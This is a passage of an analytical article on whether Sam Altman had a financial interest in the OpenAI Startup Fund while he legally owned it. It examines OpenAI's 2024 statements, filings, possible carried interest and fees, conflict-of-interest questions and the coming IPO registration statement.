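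In practice the fund is still close to OpenAI. FINTRX lists the management company's address as 1455 3rd Street in San Francisco, the same address as on the nonprofit's tax returns for 2023 and 2024.

OpenAI has a stronger position in the second fund because it is reportedly the only investor, according to Everything Startups. That fund did file a Form D, in August 2026. VCBeast reports that the form lists Hathaway as general partner and the full $400 million as sold. A sole investor can usually insist on the right to replace the manager before it commits any money. OpenAI lacked that leverage in Fund I because it had no money to withhold.

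## Whether Altman stood to gain financially

OpenAI says Altman legally owned the fund until March 2024 but had no right to any money from it. The law allows such an arrangement, and no public evidence contradicts OpenAI's account. However, the agreements that could prove it are private, and OpenAI has not publicly said who had a right to the manager's share of the profits.

### How people make money from a venture fund

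There are three ordinary ways to profit from a venture fund:

- Return on invested capital. Anyone who puts money into a fund gets a share of what it earns. Managers often invest some of their own money too, commonly 1% or 2% of total commitments, because limited partners like them to share the losses.
- Carried interest. The managers can receive this share of the profits without investing anything. Under a typical agreement the limited partners first get back what they paid in.
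- Management fees. The management company collects these whether or not the fund makes money, and its owners can usually keep what is left after salaries, rent and other costs.

In a successful fund, carried interest is usually worth the most, but it can take a decade to arrive because the fund has to sell its stakes first. The Information pointed out that this delay would make it hard for OpenAI to hire an established venture capitalist, since partners at the big firms don't like to leave before their funds pay out. Many agreements let a departing manager keep the carried interest he has already earned, so Altman's exit in March 2024 doesn't by itself show that he had no claim on the profits.

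### How an owner can have no right to the money

The fund's general partner and management company can each have an owner with no financial interest, although owning a company normally means owning its profits. Both are limited liability companies, and Delaware law lets the members of such a company divide votes and profits however they like. It also lets a person become a member without getting any share of the profits.

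OpenAI's lawyers could have kept the carried interest away from Altman in several ways:

- The general partner's operating agreement could have given Altman the votes and other people, such as Hathaway, the profits.
- Fund I's partnership agreement could have sent the carried interest to a separate company in which Altman had no stake.
- Fund I could have charged no carried interest, leaving all the gains to Microsoft and the other limited partners. This would make some sense for a fund whose purpose was partly strategic.
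- Altman could have promised to hand over whatever he received. This would be the weakest arrangement, because someone would have had to enforce the promise.

Management fees are easier to deal with. The management company could have charged nothing, or spent the whole fee on staff and other costs.

### What OpenAI said

OpenAI commented on Altman's ownership of the fund three times in early 2024. In the first comment, on 15 February, it told Axios that it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly. That explanation, as reported by Axios, did not mention profit, and OpenAI made explicit claims about money only after that.

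Two weeks later, on 1 March, Bloomberg published an estimate of Altman's wealth, which Fortune also carried. In that article, *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune*, Massa and Galpotthawela (2024) reported that, according to OpenAI spokesperson Steve Sharpe, Altman "hasn't invested his own money" in the fund, "won't profit from its gains" and would not receive any financial benefit from it. The quoted words are the reporters' paraphrase of Sharpe. Altman declined to comment.

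OpenAI made its third statement on 1 April, after the filing that removed Altman. The company told Axios, as quoted by Quartz, that the fund's initial structure "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

The table shows which kinds of profit each claim rules out, if it is true.

| Date in 2024 | OpenAI's claim | Return on invested capital | Carried interest | Management fees |
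|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The fund was in Altman's name temporarily | No | No | No |
| 1 March | He had not invested his own money | Yes | No | No |
| 1 March | He would not profit from the fund's gains | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 March | He would receive no financial benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 April | No personal investment | Yes | No | No |
| 1 April | No financial interest | Yes | Yes | Probably |

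OpenAI most likely meant "no financial interest" to cover fees as well, and most readers would take it that way. This is not certain because OpenAI was describing "the fund's initial GP structure", and fees normally go to the management company, which is a separate entity.

These statements are better evidence than a vague denial would be because they are specific and consistent with each other. Microsoft and the other limited partners had presumably read the partnership agreement, so they would have known whether the fund charged carried interest, although not necessarily how the general partner's members divided it. A false statement would also have been especially risky that week because, as Massa and Galpotthawela noted, regulators were reportedly studying Altman's internal messages to find out whether OpenAI had misled its investors.

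### The 75% figure

Massa and Galpotthawela also wrote that regulatory filings showed Altman owned "more than 75% of the fund". That figure almost certainly refers to the top ownership range on Schedule A of Form ADV, which covers the management company and not the fund's assets, so it need not contradict Sharpe.

Altman is also very unlikely to have owned 75% of the assets. He would have had to commit about $131 million of the $175.25 million, leaving about $44 million for Microsoft and everyone else. His stake would have been worth about $244 million in early 2024. Massa and Galpotthawela estimated his fortune at $2 billion or more and did not list the fund among its sources.

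The ownership range is slightly at odds with the phrase "no financial interest". Under the form's instructions, a limited liability company lists the members who contributed at least 5% of its capital or would receive at least 5% if it dissolved. Read literally, Altman's entry means that he had contributed most of the management company's capital or had a claim to most of it. But Fund I owned the start-up stakes, and a management company needs very little capital, so his claim may have been worth almost nothing.

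### What the manager's share could have been worth

A rough calculation shows how much money was at stake. The gap between the fund's gross asset value and its commitments implied a gain of about $150 million by early 2024. A 20% share of that would have been:

20% × $150 million = $30 million

The 20% is an assumption based on what venture funds usually charge, because the fund's terms are not public. At 10%, the share would have been about $15 million, and if Fund I charged no carried interest, it would have been zero. Most of the gain was probably on paper, so the $30 million would have been a claim on future profits, not cash. The share may be worth much more now if the fund's stake in Anysphere has risen in value as much as investors' interest in late 2024 suggested.

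Management fees would be on top of this. At the customary 2%, they would have come to roughly $8.5 million from October 2021 to March 2024 if Fund I paid them on its full commitments throughout. Salaries and other costs would have used up much of that. But the management company's pension plan had only five participants, according to Nongaap, so some money may well have been left for the owners.

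No public document names anyone entitled to any of this. Hathaway is the most obvious candidate for the carried interest, because partners who lead a venture fund's deals usually get a share, though OpenAI could have paid him a salary and bonus instead.

OpenAI itself is another possible recipient of the carried interest. Its nonprofit's tax returns don't list the general partner, and they probably should have if OpenAI had taken most of the general partner's profits. This is some evidence against the possibility, but an OpenAI company could have received carried interest directly from Fund I. The nonprofit would not have had to list Fund I because of a 20% share of its profits, which is well below half.

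OpenAI could settle much of this by naming the recipients of the share. If Hathaway and his colleagues held all of it, they could confirm that, and nobody would have to rely on a spokesperson's denial.

### Whether Altman had money in the fund

Each year the management company reports on Form ADV what percentage of Fund I belongs to the adviser and its related persons, who included Altman while he controlled the adviser. A figure of 0% for those years would strongly support OpenAI's claim that Altman invested nothing, but 1% or 2% would be harder to interpret, because the money could be Hathaway's.

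Neither Nongaap's article on the spring 2023 form nor the press coverage of Altman's ownership gives this percentage, but a reporter could look it up because the SEC publishes the answers. The unexplained count of 742 beneficial owners is a reason to be careful with the adviser's other figures for that year. Even a reliable figure of 0% wouldn't rule out carried interest or fees, since people can receive both without owning any of the fund.

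### Whether control was a benefit in itself

Some critics would object that control of a fund is valuable even to someone who gets no money from it. Altman could decide which start-ups received investment, and as OpenAI's chief executive he could influence which ones got early access to its models. The Information reported that OpenAI used perks and early access to win deals, and that it had invested in at least 16 companies. Founders who wanted investment or early access had good reason to stay on friendly terms with him. He was also a private investor, so their goodwill could have helped him get into other deals.

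The natural reply is that this is influence, not an economic interest. An executive who runs an ordinary corporate venture fund has the same kind of power, but people would not say that he personally profits from every start-up he picks. Altman would also have had most of this influence without the fund, because he ran OpenAI.

The reply seems right as a defence of what OpenAI said, because a person can have a lot of influence over a fund without having a financial interest in it. It is less convincing as an answer to worries about conflicts of interest, because a person can use that influence to make their other investments more valuable. Suppose Altman already owned shares in a start-up and then had Fund I invest in it at a higher price. His shares would probably have gained value, even though Fund I had paid him nothing.

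There is no good evidence that the fund invested in companies Altman had personally backed. Massa and Galpotthawela name Reddit, the fusion company Helion Energy, the longevity company Retro Biosciences, Instacart and Neuralink among the companies he had backed. None of them appears in Everything Startups' list of the fund's notable investments. But both lists are incomplete, and many of Altman's holdings are private.

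In *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*, Mathews (2023) found from public filings and a records request that the university's endowment had invested in OpenAI, the OpenAI Startup Fund and Altman's own venture firm, Hydrazine Capital. Altman set up Hydrazine in 2012 with his brother Jack, and by March 2024 he had about $1.2 billion of his own wealth in its funds, according to Massa and Galpotthawela. He raised and invested other people's money at both Hydrazine and the OpenAI fund, but OpenAI says he had none of his own money in the OpenAI fund and no share of its gains.

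Michigan invested $75 million in Hydrazine's fourth fund in the first half of 2023, around the time Altman reported Fund I's larger total to the SEC. Running OpenAI's fund may have made him more attractive to an investor like Michigan, but the effect was probably small, because Michigan had already put $105 million into an earlier Hydrazine fund and was also an investor in OpenAI. Since Michigan is a public university, another records request might reveal the OpenAI fund's fees, although endowments often keep such terms confidential.

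In December 2023 an OpenAI spokeswoman told Mathews that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments". This is hard to reconcile with Toner's later statement that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund. Both accounts could be true if Altman didn't consider the fund one of his investments, which would be understandable if he had no money in it. In that case, his lack of a financial interest would have helped keep the board from learning that he controlled the fund.

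### OpenAI's registration statement

OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public may eventually produce a better source. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed a registration statement with the SEC, as reported in Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). A registration statement describes a company's business, finances and risks before a share offering. Filing confidentially lets the SEC start its review before the details become public, as explained in Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

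The document still appears to be confidential. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

The IPO filing should bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake, as Chang (2026) predicted in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*. Under SEC rules, a company must describe transactions worth more than $120,000 if one of its directors or executives has a material interest in them. The description normally goes back three full financial years. If OpenAI filed publicly in 2027, the description would therefore start in January 2024 and include only the last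 three months of Altman's ownership of the fund. If OpenAI waited until 2028, it wouldn't have to cover his ownership at all.

OpenAI could also reasonably leave the fund out if Altman had no financial interest in it, so an omission would be consistent with its account but would do little to confirm it. An explicit statement about who received the fund's profits would be much stronger evidence than anything a spokesperson has told reporters, because OpenAI's directors would have to sign the document and investors could sue over a false statement in it.
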